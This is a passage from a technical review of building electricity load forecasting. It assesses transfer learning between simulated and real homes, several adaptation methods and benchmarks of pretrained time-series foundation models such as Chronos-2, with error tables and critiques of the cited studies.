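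These divisions also changed more than one property at a time. Builders use different walls in different climates, so the homes with concrete-block walls also tend to be in warmer places. Dhruva and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how much the groups' distributions differed. For outdoor temperature, it was 0.18 between homes with wood siding and homes with concrete block, larger than between several pairs of climate zones. Between the heating groups it never exceeded 0.021, so the heating comparison comes closest to isolating a single property.

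Simulating the same home twice, once with each heater, would remove the problem. NLR already publishes simulations of energy upgrades to the building stock, but neither Buildings-900K nor RESCAST-100K uses them.

The errors were far higher on real homes. TSMixer, trained on 400 simulated homes from the 13 states and Puerto Rico, had an NRMSE of 75.6% on 1,407 Swiss homes, 92.3% on a collection of 255 British homes, 88.9% on another collection of 20, and 95.7% on one other home. TimeXer's NRMSE on that last home was 206%.

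Dhruva and colleagues conclude that probabilistic forecasts transfer well, because the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) on real homes was similar to or lower than on simulated ones. But the CRPS is in the same units as the load, so it tends to be lower for homes that use less electricity. TSMixer's CRPS fell from 0.174 on familiar simulated homes to 0.050 on the 255 British homes, even though its percentage error more than doubled. To support their conclusion, they would have to divide the CRPS by each home's average load.

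### Whether occupants are the obstacle

TSMixer performed a point or two worse when moved to another climate or type of wall, and 32 to 52 points worse when moved to real homes. This suggests that occupants' behaviour hinders transfer more than climate or construction does. Dhruva and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the randomness of real occupants and the variety of their appliances. Emami and colleagues also acknowledge that their simulated occupants are more predictable than real people.

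Real homes were harder to forecast than simulated ones in the persistence results in *BuildingsBench*. A seven-day average had an error of 55% on simulated homes and 78% on real ones. It has no trained parameters, so transfer loss can't explain the difference.

Random behaviour adds irreducible error. Transfer loss would arise if real people had regular habits that differed from the simulated ones, such as eating dinner two hours later. Dhruva and colleagues can't separate the two because they report neither a persistence forecast nor a local model for the real homes. *BuildingsBench* reports both, and its results point mostly to irreducible error.

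The training and test homes also differed in much more than their occupants. Of the 953 real homes in *BuildingsBench*, 932 are British and only five are American, whereas 611 of the 970 real commercial buildings are American. Transfer to commercial buildings may have been better partly because most of them are in the United States, the country that the simulations represent.

The simulated and real series may not measure the same thing. Emami and colleagues extracted each simulated building's total site energy, which normally includes gas and other fuels. If it does here, the "load" of a gas-heated simulated home includes its heating, while the real meters recorded only electricity. Their documentation also describes averaging the readings within each hour for real buildings, but London's half-hourly kilowatt-hour readings would need to be summed. Averaging them would halve the load of the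 713 London homes.

The simulated homes probably used more than ten times as much energy as the real ones. The seven-day average had a CRPS of 0.72 on simulated homes and 0.063 on real ones, even though its percentage error was higher on the real ones. Persistence forecasts adjust to any scale, but a transformer trained mostly on much larger loads may not.

*RESCAST-100K* has a similar mismatch. Its real homes are mostly Swiss and British, and Dhruva and colleagues did not choose the training homes to resemble them. They did identify simulated homes that would have been a closer match, using Washington and Oregon for the British homes and Minnesota, Wisconsin and Michigan for the Swiss ones. The Jensen–Shannon divergence in total load between these matched groups and the real homes was between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with 0.21 between simulated homes in hot, humid climates and those in cold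 ones.

Training on the matched homes might help, but similar distributions don't guarantee it. The divergence doesn't depend on the order of the readings, so randomly shuffling a home's hourly readings wouldn't change it but would make the load much harder to forecast.

Pretraining can help even when household habits differ between countries. *Load Forecasting for Households and Energy Communities* (2025) pretrained models on synthetic profiles of German households and used them for British ones. After further training on two months of British data, these models had lower error than models trained from scratch, but the benefit faded as more local data became available. The paper recommends that a new energy community rely on a persistence forecast until it has about nine months of data, so the advantage had limited practical use.

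Missing inputs explain little of the gap, at least in simulation. When Dhruva and colleagues hid most of the weather, thermostat and building data, TSMixer's error on simulated homes rose only from 42.1% to 43.5%. The short load history may matter more. The four days before a Saturday don't include any of the previous weekend, and the inputs they list don't include the day of the week. A home that is busier at weekends would then be hard to predict, whether it is simulated or real. Their readings are quarter-hourly, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with the hourly ones from *BuildingsBench*.

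The indoor temperature forecasts don't fit well with the idea that what a model learns about physics transfers to new buildings while what it learns about behaviour doesn't. Temperature depends heavily on walls, weather and heating, yet TSMixer's temperature error tripled from 1.2% on familiar simulated homes to 3.7% on the 255 British homes, while its error for total load only doubled. Occupants also affect temperature by opening windows and turning down thermostats, but differences in construction and heating between American and British homes could easily produce the same result.

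A direct test would keep the buildings and weather fixed and change only the occupants. *Very Exciting* (2026), a study of heating control, uses a simulator called BuilDa that lets users set building properties, occupancy and weather separately. A researcher could train a model on homes whose residents leave at eight and return at six, and test it on identical homes whose residents work nights. Training a second model on the night workers' homes would show how much of the error came from transfer and how much from the irregularity of the new routine.

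## Transfers between real buildings and methods of adaptation

Moving a model between real buildings changes the occupants, the equipment and often the climate. The simplest test is direct transfer, training a model on one building (the source) and using it unchanged on another (the target). If the forecasts are poor, a forecaster can rescale the data, look for a better source or adapt the model to the target. Each option assumes that the source and target have something in common.

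### From Denmark to Switzerland

*Uncertainty-Aware Transfer Learning for Cross-Building Energy Forecasting* examines transfer from a university teaching building in Aalborg, Denmark, with about two years of data, to NEST, a Swiss research building with nine months of data. NEST contains two residential units, an office and a research module. The researchers trained a transformer with 806,000 parameters on the Danish building and tested it on the Swiss one in June and July. They normalised each building's load so that 0 was the lowest value in its training data and 1 the highest.

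| Forecast for the Swiss building | MAE | RMSE | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday's load | 0.0044 | 0.0352 | −0.862 |
| LSTM trained in Denmark, unchanged | 0.0060 | 0.0266 | −0.005 |
| Transformer trained in Denmark, unchanged | 15.037 | 15.038 | −364,644 |
| Same transformer, all layers retrained | 0.0068 | 0.0256 | −0.056 |
| Same transformer, output layer retrained | 0.0051 | 0.0255 | −0.046 |

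An error of 15 is fifteen times the building's entire range of load in training. This looks like a scaling fault, although the researchers conclude that direct transfer is infeasible between buildings this different. The MAE and RMSE are almost identical, which is only possible if nearly all the errors are the same size, so subtracting a constant would have removed almost all of the error. The transformer also had an MAE of 15.745 on validation data from its own Danish building, so the move to Switzerland can't be the main cause. The LSTM was transferred between the same buildings without adaptation, and its RMSE was only 4% above that of the best adapted transformer.

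Retraining the output layer cut the MAE by more than 99.9%, but that layer includes constants that can cancel a fixed offset. The $R^2$ was still −0.046, meaning that the squared error was 4.6% higher than that of always forecasting the average test load. That standard is slightly unfair because the average isn't known in advance, but repeating the previous day's load also had a lower MAE than any version of the transformer. There is therefore little sign that training on Danish data gave the transformer useful information about daily or weekly cycles. The researchers attribute the negative $R^2$ to sudden spikes, the change of season after the training period, and the zeros they used for meters that only one building had.

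### Rescaling each building

Rescaling lets one model serve buildings of very different sizes. A common method uses the target's average load $\mu_T$ and standard deviation $\sigma_T$. The shared model $g$ receives the standardised load, and the computer converts its forecast back to kilowatts:

$$\hat y_T=\mu_T+\sigma_T\,g\!\left(\frac{x-\mu_T}{\sigma_T}\right).$$

After rescaling, an office that averages 200 kW with a standard deviation of 80 kW gives the model the same inputs as one that averages 20 kW with a standard deviation of 8 kW, provided that their loads rise and fall together. Rescaling corrects only for differences in level and spread, so it can't fix a model that predicts low Saturday demand for a home that is busy at weekends.

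The method also needs target data that represent the period being forecast. Suppose an electrically heated home averages 1 kW in spring, with a standard deviation of 0.3 kW, and 3 kW in winter. Standardised with the spring figures, the winter load averages 6.7, which is probably far outside anything in the training data. Scaling by the lowest and highest load can also squeeze all the other readings into a narrow band if one reading is faulty or exceptional. In the Swiss building, the RMSE and $R^2$ imply that the test load had a standard deviation of only about 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1.

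### Choosing the source

Choosing a more suitable source building might reduce the need for adaptation. Some researchers choose the building whose past load correlates most strongly with the target's. Others use dynamic time warping, which stretches one load curve in time to match another and then measures the remaining distance. Both methods assume that buildings with similar past loads will also respond similarly to weather, holidays and other inputs.

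In *Transfer Learning on Transformers for Building Energy Consumption Forecasting*, researchers at Massey University in New Zealand compared 16 sites as sources for transfer, using two years of data. Each site had between one and 251 buildings. The researchers trained a transformer on the first 70% of each site's record and tested it on the last 10% of every site's record.

Similarity in climate zone and weather inputs was a poor guide to how well a model would transfer. The sites Rat and Mouse match Robin in both, but their models had day-ahead errors of 0.296 and 0.374 on Robin, measured as MAE on rescaled load. Robin's own model had an error of 0.254. The error of Mouse's model was therefore 47% higher, while the model from Fox had an error of 0.265, only 4% higher.

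Fox had 127 buildings and Mouse had fewer than ten, which may explain part of the difference. Models from source sites with more buildings tended to have lower average error at other sites (correlation −0.44). At eight sites, the Fox model beat the local model, a transformer trained only on the site's own data, by up to 8.2%. At those sites, any loss from transfer was smaller than the local model's learning error.

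The Massey researchers recommend trying each candidate source separately before combining the best ones. This testing requires some data from the target building, so a completely new building would have to rely on general similarity to the sources or on a large, varied pool of them.

### Retraining all or part of a network

Fine-tuning every layer can in principle correct any mismatch, but with a few weeks of data it may also overwrite useful patterns. Fine-tuning only the output layer is less risky because it changes far fewer parameters, but it relies on the earlier layers already extracting the right information from the inputs.

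The Swiss test doesn't show which approach is better, because retraining only the model's 455-parameter output layer gave nearly the same RMSE as retraining all 806,000 parameters. In *BuildingsBench*, however, adjusting only the last layer worked poorly for homes.

The Massey team trained a transformer on all 16 sites together and then fine-tuned every layer for each site. Before fine-tuning, this pooled model made more accurate day-ahead forecasts than the local model at 15 of the 16 sites. After fine-tuning, it was more accurate at all 16, with errors 1.4% to 15.6% lower. The best transfer methods improved forecasts by an average of 12.8% at sites with fewer than ten buildings and 5.5% at sites with more than 70, as would be expected if pooling mainly makes up for a shortage of data. The local models were also transformers, which need a lot of data, so the gain over a simpler local model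 might be smaller.

Self-supervised pretraining changes what the network learns before fine-tuning. In *Distributed JEPA*, Toderean, Cioara and colleagues (2026) converted each hour of load into 256 numbers that describe the hour and its surroundings, then trained a network to predict these numbers for the next 24 hours instead of the load itself. They hoped the network would learn general patterns and ignore noise peculiar to one building. A decoder, partly specific to each building, converts the predicted numbers into kilowatt-hours.

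The researchers pretrained a self-supervised network on 828 mostly non-residential buildings and tested it on 36 others. For comparison, they trained an ordinary transformer on the same descriptions and retrained its output layers for each test building. The ordinary transformer had a lower MAE in all five groups of buildings, by 1% to 16%, but the self-supervised network had a higher $R^2$ in three. The self-supervised network was more accurate when hours of data were missing at random, but less accurate when the researchers added noise.

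In four of the five groups, its median $R^2$ on the unseen buildings was about as high as on the training buildings, or higher. But both methods used 70% of each test building's record, or about 17 months, for adaptation. The test therefore supports reusing the network on an established building, but gives little evidence that it would work on a new one with a few weeks of readings.

### Learning a good starting point

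Ordinary pooled training looks for parameters that work well across many buildings before any adaptation. Meta-learning looks for parameters that will work well after a small amount of it. During training, the computer takes a building $c$, adapts the shared parameters $\theta$ on a few of its days, and measures the error on other days:

$$\theta_c=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_c^{\text{few days}}(\theta),\qquad \min_\theta\sum_c L_c^{\text{other days}}(\theta_c).$$

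Here $L_c$ is the forecast error on the building and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. Repeating this on many buildings should give the model a starting point from which it can adapt to a new building with only a few days of data.

Suppose that Saturday's load is 0.3 times Friday's in offices and 1.2 times in homes. A model that initially predicts 0.75 is wrong by 0.45 for both. If it then adjusts 80% of the way to the value observed on one Saturday, it predicts 0.39 for the office and 1.11 for the home, so the error falls to 0.09. The method assumes that the first few days are typical and that the new building differs from the training buildings in the same ways that they differ from one another. If that Saturday fell in a holiday, the same adjustment would move the model in the wrong direction. Li, Cheng and Weng (2026) also note in *From Shared Demand Patterns to Local Uncertainty*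 that this kind of training needs an additional optimisation procedure.

### Generating parameters for each consumer

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the parameters of another network. Given a description $v_c$ of a consumer, the hypernetwork $h$ produces the forecasting network's parameters, $\theta_c=h(v_c)$. Two consumers can therefore get different forecasts from the same past load without separately trained models. This assumes that the description captures the differences that matter, and that the training data include enough consumers to learn how those differences should change the parameters. The second requirement is demanding because even a small LSTM with one input and 64 hidden units has 16,896 parameters in its gates.

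Danish and Grolinger (2025), in *Leveraging Hypernetworks and Learnable Kernels for Consumer Energy Forecasting*, used a hypernetwork to set the parameters of an LSTM and added a combination of polynomial and radial basis functions to help it fit nonlinear patterns. They tested the method on student residences, detached homes, a townhouse and a home with an electric car, and it beat ten others, including an LSTM and a transformer, on every consumer type. All of these consumers are residential, so the result doesn't extend to offices or factories. Testing transfer would also require leaving a consumer out of the hypernetwork's training.

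The description can cover external conditions as well as the consumer. *Leveraging External Factors in Household-Level Electrical Consumption Forecasting using Hypernetworks* (2025) found that hypernetworks could use external factors without making household forecasts worse.

### Small corrections to a shared model

A utility with 100,000 customers may not want to store and update 100,000 networks. Li and colleagues keep one shared model and correct only its output layer. If $W_0$ is the shared matrix of output weights, customer $c$ gets

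$$W_c=W_0+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{c,k}\,B_kA_k.$$

Each product $B_kA_k$ is a correction for one group of loads, and the weights $\alpha_{c,k}$ add up to 1 for each customer. The corrections use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), in which $B_k$ has few columns and $A_k$ has few rows, so each correction needs few numbers. For example, a matrix with 24 rows and 64 columns has 1,536 entries, but a correction of rank 2 needs only $2\times(24+64)=176$ numbers.

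The training has four steps:

1. Train the shared model on all the loads, then freeze it.
2. Describe each load by its typical week, its variation from week to week and its size, and sort the loads into 15 overlapping groups.
3. Train one correction for each group.
4. Train the corrections together with a small network that adjusts each customer's weights.

A forecast for a supply point that serves both homes and shops can combine the corrections for two groups. This approach assumes that a new customer's needs lie between those of the existing groups and that only the last layer has to change.

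Li and colleagues tested the method on 590 residential, commercial and industrial loads from a synthetic American dataset. They trained on data from January to October 2018 and tested day-ahead forecasts for the first 30 days of December. The corrections reduced the shared model's RMSE from 4.87 to 4.50 kW and its MAE from 1.79 to 1.60 kW. The improvement seems to come from the corrections, since an ordinary LSTM performed about the same as the uncorrected model, with an RMSE of 4.90 kW and an MAE of 1.77 kW.

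The same 590 loads appear in training and testing, so the improvement in forecasts has not been tested on new customers. The researchers also excluded loads whose hourly demand rarely reached 4 kW, which would remove many ordinary homes. Their storage figures are inconsistent, because they give a total of 0.58 MiB for the model but report 2.1 million parameters for the corrections, which would take about 2 MiB even at one byte each.

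### A correction that brought the load back too soon

Instead of changing a model's parameters, a forecaster can correct its output with examples from the past. Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *A Model-Agnostic Correction Framework for Short-Term Building Load Forecasting*, search the building's own training data for moments when the recent load and the weather forecast were similar to today's. They average what the load did after those moments to get $\tilde y$, then blend it with the original forecast $\hat y$:

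$$\hat y_{\text{new}}=(1-\alpha)\,\hat y+\alpha\,\tilde y.$$

The blending weight $\alpha$ is the one that works best on validation data. Zhou and colleagues tested the correction on nine simulated buildings and 22 real ones on two American campuses, with eight forecasting models and horizons of up to 18 hours. It reduced the average squared error in 30 of the 31 buildings. The reduction was 34% for the simulated buildings but only 8% on one campus and 5% on the other, probably because simulated loads repeat themselves more closely.

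The clearest failure occurred at a building at the University of Central Florida. In August 2019 its hourly load fell from around 150 kWh to below 20 kWh and stayed there. The search found past cases in which the load had soon recovered, so the correction wrongly added a recovery to the forecast.

| Average over the next 18 hours | Just after the fall, 9 August | Three days later, 12 August |
|---|---|---|
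| Actual load | 17.6 kWh | 17.8 kWh |
| Original forecast | 54.6 kWh | 17.2 kWh |
| Load after similar past moments | 150.1 kWh | 87.0 kWh |
| Corrected forecast, with $\alpha=0.5$ | 102.3 kWh | 52.1 kWh |

On 9 August the original neural network also predicted some recovery, and the correction raised its RMSE from 38 to 86 kWh. The failure three days later is more revealing because the network had by then adjusted to the low load. Its RMSE was only 1.0 kWh, and the correction raised it to 34 kWh.

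The search made this mistake because it compares standardised summaries of the load by their direction and ignores their length. A load slightly below average and one far below average can therefore look almost the same. On 12 August, the retrieved cases had a similarity score of 0.98 out of 1, although their loads were much higher. The validation data contained no hour below about 79 kWh, so validation could not reveal the risk of giving the past cases half the weight. Zhou and colleagues suggest checking that the retrieved loads have a similar level and reducing $\alpha$ when they don't.

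This correction used only the building's own history, but the same problem can arise when the examples come from other buildings. A method that searches for familiar patterns needs a way to detect when none fits.

### When other buildings made forecasts worse

The easiest way to measure negative transfer is to train one model on the target alone and another on the target plus other data. The Massey researchers did this for many combinations of sites. The table gives the day-ahead MAE for some of them.

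| Target site | Other sites in training | Local model | Joint model | Joint model after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | Robin | 0.359 | 0.313 | 0.311 |
| Gator | Bull | 0.292 | 0.312 | 0.289 |
| Gator | All 15 others | 0.292 | 0.323 | 0.288 |
| Peacock | Wolf | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.320 |

The extra data improved accuracy at Crow but reduced it at Gator and Peacock. Fine-tuning reversed the loss at Gator, but only partly at Peacock. Negative transfer was more common at longer horizons. In four-day forecasts, the model trained on all 16 sites did worse than the local model at eight of them, by up to 8% at Fox. After fine-tuning, it did better than the local model at every site.

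Differences in weather data explain little of the loss in these pairs, although the researchers consider them the most important cause. Removing some of Wolf's weather variables to match Peacock's left Peacock's error at 0.329. Matching Bull's inputs to those of Gator, the only site without weather data, lowered Gator's error only from 0.312 to 0.308. Differences in how the buildings use electricity may matter more.

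Each site can contain several types of building, so these losses between sites can't be attributed to any one type. Toderean and colleagues and Li and colleagues don't report results by building type either. A direct test would be to train one model on offices and another on the same offices plus some schools, then compare both on offices that neither had seen. Repeating the test with homes, and then with factories, in place of the schools would show which types make forecasts for offices less accurate.

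### How soon a local model catches up

The researchers who moved the transformer from Denmark to Switzerland suggest that meaningful transfer needs about three months of data from the target building. In a separate experiment with a shorter training run, their error fell from 0.404 with two weeks of data to 0.163 with three months and 0.053 with all seven months. Repeating yesterday's load, which needs only one day of data, had an error of 0.0044, about a twelfth of the seven-month figure. They also didn't train a model on the Swiss building alone, so it is unknown how much data such a model would need to match the transferred one.

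At the Massey sites, local transformer models were still less accurate than the fine-tuned pooled model after about 17 months. In *BuildingsBench*, boosted trees trained on six months of a building's data were also less accurate than the fine-tuned model on commercial buildings, but only slightly less accurate on homes.

A simple calculation shows why no single number of months can apply to every building. Suppose that a local linear regression has $p$ coefficients and trains on $n$ independent days. If the inputs are normally distributed and the irreducible error has standard deviation $\sigma$, its expected squared learning error is $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$. It beats an imported model with transfer loss $L^2$ once this falls below $L^2$, which happens when

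$$n>p+1+p\left(\frac{\sigma}{L}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the irreducible error is 70% of average load at a home and 8% at an office, and an imported model's gap is 20% at both. A local model with ten coefficients then needs 134 days of data to match the imported model at the home, but only 13 at the office. If fine-tuning halves the imported model's gap at the home, the local model needs more than 500 days there. These figures are optimistic for the local model, because neighbouring days are not independent, and 13 days in spring include no winter weather and perhaps no public holiday.

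## Tests of pretrained general forecasting models

A transferred model needs a suitable source building and usually some data from the target building to adapt to. A foundation model, pretrained on time series from many fields, could work without either. Researchers who tested such models on buildings in 2025 got mediocre results. Newer ones beat trained models in a broad 2026 benchmark, but their lead depends heavily on the kind of load.

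### How a foundation model forecasts a new series

Suppose a forecaster has three weeks of quarter-hourly readings from an office, 2,016 in all, and wants to predict the next day's load. The software rescales the readings so that large and small offices are comparable. It also cuts them into patches, which are runs of consecutive readings. With 32 readings per patch, the example length Obermeier and colleagues give, the three weeks become 63 patches of eight hours each. A small network converts each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the load over those hours.

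The day ahead adds three patches with no load in them. Attention computes how much each known patch should contribute to filling them. In simplified form, the weight of patch $j$ in the calculation for patch $i$ is

$$w_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_l \exp(q_i\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)},$$

where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors that the network calculates from the two embeddings, and $d$ is their length. The weight is large when the vectors point in similar directions, so Monday morning's forecast can draw mostly on earlier Monday mornings. Patches also save a lot of work. Comparing all 63 with one another takes about 4,000 comparisons, while comparing all the single readings would take about four million.

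Chronos-2, which appears in most of the recent tests, also accepts covariates such as temperature and holiday markers. These enter as extra series, and the forecaster supplies their values for the day ahead. If load rose on the cold days in the context, attention between the series can raise the forecast for another cold day. According to Obermeier and colleagues, Chronos-2 learned to combine series in this way entirely from synthetic data.

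The output is a set of quantiles for each future step. The 90% quantile, for example, is a level that the load should stay below nine times in ten. A model can learn quantiles by minimising the pinball loss,

$$\rho_q(y,\hat y)=2\,\big(q-\mathbf 1\{y<\hat y\}\big)\,(y-\hat y),$$

in which $\mathbf 1\{y<\hat y\}$ is 1 if the forecast was too high and 0 otherwise. At $q=0.9$, a forecast 1 kW too low costs 1.8 and one 1 kW too high costs 0.2, which pushes the forecast up to the right level.

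During pretraining, the computer hides parts of many series, compares the model's output with the hidden values and adjusts the model's parameters. The parameters then stay fixed. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, report that Chronos-2 has 120 million parameters and a maximum context of 8,192 readings. That context covers 341 days of hourly data or 85 days of quarter-hourly data.

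Any information specific to this office therefore has to come from the context and the covariates. The context can show a usual Saturday, but it helps much less with an event it doesn't contain.

### The FETS benchmark

Obermeier and colleagues compared six foundation models with random forests and XGBoost, a widely used version of boosted trees, on 54 energy series. Each foundation model forecast one, two and three days ahead, with three context lengths and 35 starting points per series, for a total of 17,010 experiments per model. The random forests and XGBoost trained on each series' full earlier history, with automatic input selection and 250 trials to find good settings. Unlike many tests, this one used archived weather forecasts that would have been available at the time.

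Chronos-2 with covariates had the lowest median NRMSE, at 47.2%, compared with 61.1% for XGBoost. TiRex-2, which builds on a newer variant of the LSTM, was close behind at 47.4%. None of the 54 series appears in the models' disclosed pretraining data, and the foundation models still led on the series least likely to have leaked into it.

These medians cover 54 series, which include electricity prices, reserve activations, and wind and solar power as well as load. Covariates helped most with wind and solar, where they cut Chronos-2's median error from 56.2% to 34.7%, but made little difference to load forecasts.

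| Median NRMSE | System and industrial load | Homes | Vehicle charging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of series | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Chronos-2 without covariates | 4.1% | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| Chronos-2 with covariates | 3.8% | 79.1% | 74.0% |
| Chronos-2 fine-tuned on the series | 14.0% | 78.6% | 86.8% |
| FlowState, without covariates | 5.0% | 77.5% | 69.4% |
| XGBoost, one step at a time | 6.3% | 98.5% | 83.8% |
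| XGBoost, all steps at once | 5.2% | 78.3% | 84.5% |

The load category consists of the loads of Germany, France and California and the combined load of two industrial sites. Its low errors are for aggregate loads, so they provide almost no evidence about accuracy on a single factory.

For homes, the result depends on how the researchers used XGBoost. The ordinary version forecasts the next quarter-hour, treats that forecast as a meter reading and repeats this up to 288 times, so its mistakes can accumulate. The other version forecasts all the steps together and is trained to minimise squared error, which suits a comparison by NRMSE. It did as well as Chronos-2 on homes. The foundation models without covariates all had errors between 77.5% and 80.0%, close to the *BuildingsBench* transformer's error on other homes. Since such different methods have nearly the same error, most of it is probably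 irreducible with these inputs.

Errors on vehicle charging vary widely around the median. FlowState had a median error of 31% on a Chinese urban charging series and 116% on British home charging, so neither figure is a good guide to errors on chargers in general.

The forecastability index separates these cases fairly well. It is 0.74 for Germany's load, 0.42 for ten Berlin homes combined and between 0.13 and 0.23 for single homes. Across all 54 series, it had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy for Chronos-2 and TiRex-2. Obermeier and colleagues also summed growing numbers of homes, industrial sites and charging stations, and the error fell each time. They recommend forecasting for communities or parts of the grid instead of single homes. This makes sense where a community shares its batteries, but it doesn't help a household that has to run its own battery.

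The fine-tuned Chronos-2 was the most accurate model in 18% of the experiments, more than any other, but its error on system load was nearly four times that of Chronos-2 without fine-tuning. Obermeier and colleagues fine-tuned on one series at a time. They note that the model's documentation recommends fine-tuning only on collections of about a hundred series or more, because the model may otherwise overfit.

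### Three levels of the grid

Forecasters can train stronger models than XGBoost. Hertel and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, compared Chronos-2 with nine trained models, including several neural networks. They tested the models on load from the control area of TransnetBW, which operates the transmission grid in the German state of Baden-Württemberg, from 200 low-voltage feeders in the same state, and from 287 Portuguese customers. The table gives the mean absolute error of the 96-hour forecasts, as a share of average load, for some of the models.

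| | Control area | Feeders | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence forecast | 5.5% | 33.5% | 10.4% |
| Linear regression | 3.7% | 24.2% | 9.8% |
| LightGBM | 2.9% | 21.1% | 8.9% |
| LSTM | 2.5% | 20.6% | 9.1% |
| Transformer | 2.2% | 19.2% | 8.0% |
| Chronos-2 | 2.9% | 19.4% | 7.9% |

The best model reduced the persistence forecast's error by 59.6% in the control area, 42.3% on the feeders and 23.3% for the customers. Hertel and colleagues conclude that a simple forecast is easier to beat on highly aggregated load than on volatile load. That fits the results for the control area and the feeders but not for the customers, whose load was far less volatile than the feeders'. The customers' load may repeat so regularly that copying the last similar day already works well. The feeders also carry the output of rooftop solar panels, which a model with weather inputs can predict but a persistence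 forecast can't.

In the control area, Chronos-2's error was 30% higher than the transformer's and about the same as LightGBM's. Its largest errors were around holidays. It forecast too much load for Good Friday 2024 and for Christmas Eve, which is not an official holiday. It forecast Ascension Day accurately but not the long weekend that followed. After the winter holidays, its forecasts were slow to return to the normal level.

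The length of the context helps to explain this. With 341 days of hourly data, the context for Good Friday 2024 began in late April 2023, about two weeks after the previous Good Friday. The context for Christmas never includes the previous Christmas, whereas the trained transformer had learned from nine Christmases by December 2024. Calendar markers are of limited use when the context has few examples of the days they mark. Hertel and colleagues gave Chronos-2 extra markers for long weekends and school holidays, but its error fell only from 187 to 180 MW, compared with 144 MW for the transformer.

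Chronos-2 was the most accurate model from two to six hours ahead in the control area, up to six hours ahead on the feeders, and up to 31 hours ahead for the customers. The transformer's error grew more slowly with the horizon than Chronos-2's.

Chronos-2 narrowly beat the transformer on average across the Portuguese customers, but when Hertel and colleagues ran a significance test for each customer, it was significantly better for 14% of them and significantly worse for 39%. Its large gains on customers with high errors outweighed many small losses in the average. The forecasts were also not zero-shot, because its pretraining had included the training part of this dataset. On the feeders, which were not in its pretraining data, it was better on 20% and worse on 46%.

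Hertel and colleagues then removed inputs to see which ones mattered:

- With one week of context, Chronos-2 barely beat the persistence forecast. A month was nearly as good as the maximum.
- Covariates made both Chronos-2 and the transformer more accurate on all three datasets. The gain was larger in the control area and on the feeders, where solar panels offset part of the demand, than for the customers.
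- A transformer retrained every month was more accurate than one retrained once a year, in the control area and on the feeders.

The last result might favour a foundation model in practice, because its context is updated with each new reading. Obermeier and colleagues suggest that this could often make retraining unnecessary, but they didn't test it systematically.

Differences in inputs and test periods may explain why Chronos-2 beat boosted trees on system load in the FETS benchmark but only matched them in the Karlsruhe benchmark. The tree models in FETS used at most 20 earlier readings, plus averages and other summaries of no more than the past day, whereas LightGBM in Karlsruhe received a full week of readings. FETS tested most series on about 47 days, while the Karlsruhe benchmark tested the control area on two whole years, including holidays. FETS also trained no neural networks from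 scratch, so it doesn't show whether Chronos-2 would have beaten the kind of model that won in Karlsruhe.

### Why the 2025 results were weaker

Mulayim, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Time-Series Foundation Models Perform Building Energy Management Tasks?*, compared six earlier foundation models with simple statistical ones. Their test on unfamiliar electricity data used 30 apartments. Given a week of half-hourly readings, the best foundation model, TimesFM, forecast the next day with an RMSE of 735 W. AutoARIMA, a classical method that forecasts from recent loads and its own recent errors, had an RMSE of 746 W when fitted afresh to each week of readings. The first version of Chronos had an RMSE of 830 W, and Uni2TS produced such extreme outliers that its RMSE was 341 kW.

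The models ranked quite differently on Portuguese customers from the same source that Hertel and colleagues used. Chronos, whose pretraining had included this dataset, had less than half of AutoARIMA's error. Leakage may explain part of that advantage, but it can't explain all of it, because Uni2TS had not trained on the dataset and did about as well with a week of context. The Portuguese load may have patterns that AutoARIMA misses.

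In *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models*, Park, Germain and colleagues (2025) studied eight zones of a net-zero energy office building in Japan. They forecast six hours ahead from a single day of 15-minute readings and left out weekends. The table shows each model's mean absolute error divided by the error from simply repeating the previous day's load.

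| | Lighting and appliances | Heating, cooling and ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos, zero-shot | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| TimesFM, zero-shot | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Temporal fusion transformer, trained on the building | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Chronos after full fine-tuning | 0.15 | 0.20 |

All the pretrained models easily beat a forecast that repeats yesterday's load, but for lighting and appliances their zero-shot error was about twice that of a model trained on three months of the building's data. Fine-tuning Chronos on the same three months brought its error below that model's. This took 1,000 training steps, or about 23 minutes. Low-rank adaptation took about ten minutes and was almost as accurate.

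The most likely reason these results look worse than those of 2026 is that the models received less past data as context. Park and colleagues gave the models one day and attribute the gap largely to that. Mulayim and colleagues gave at most a week, which in Karlsruhe was barely enough to beat persistence. In the FETS benchmark, accuracy kept improving as the context grew to about 2,000 readings, or three weeks.

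Both sets of load forecasts also lacked covariates, which could well matter for an office with electric heating and cooling. Their absence can't explain much for homes, since adding covariates to Chronos-2 slightly increased its error on homes in the FETS benchmark.

It is harder to credit the newer models themselves, because none of these studies ran a model from 2024 and its successor on the same unseen building with the same inputs. Model size doesn't seem to be decisive, since Kaljevic and colleagues found that Moirai 2.0, with 11 million parameters, beat TimesFM 2.5, with 200 million, on all three of their load series.

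It isn't clear that foundation models have improved relative to other methods at forecasting load for single homes. In 2025 the best foundation model was 1.5% ahead of a statistical method, and in 2026 Chronos-2 was level with the better version of XGBoost. Much of the apparent progress comes from tests on other kinds of data, especially national load and renewable generation, where there is more error left to remove.

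### When the covariates are wrong

A model that uses tomorrow's temperature depends on the weather forecast. Kaljevic and colleagues measured this dependence with five years of hourly load from each of New England, California and an unnamed North American utility. For each covariate, they fitted a simple statistical model and took the standard deviation of its errors. They then added random noise to the covariate's true future values, in multiples of that standard deviation. The strongest competitor to Chronos-2 was TimesNet, a neural network trained from scratch on each series.

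The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for day-ahead forecasts in California. The covariates were temperature and the output of wind and solar plants.

| Future covariates | TimesNet | Chronos-2, zero-shot | Chronos-2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08% | 2.72% | 2.55% |
| Exact | 2.40% | 2.47% | 2.13% |
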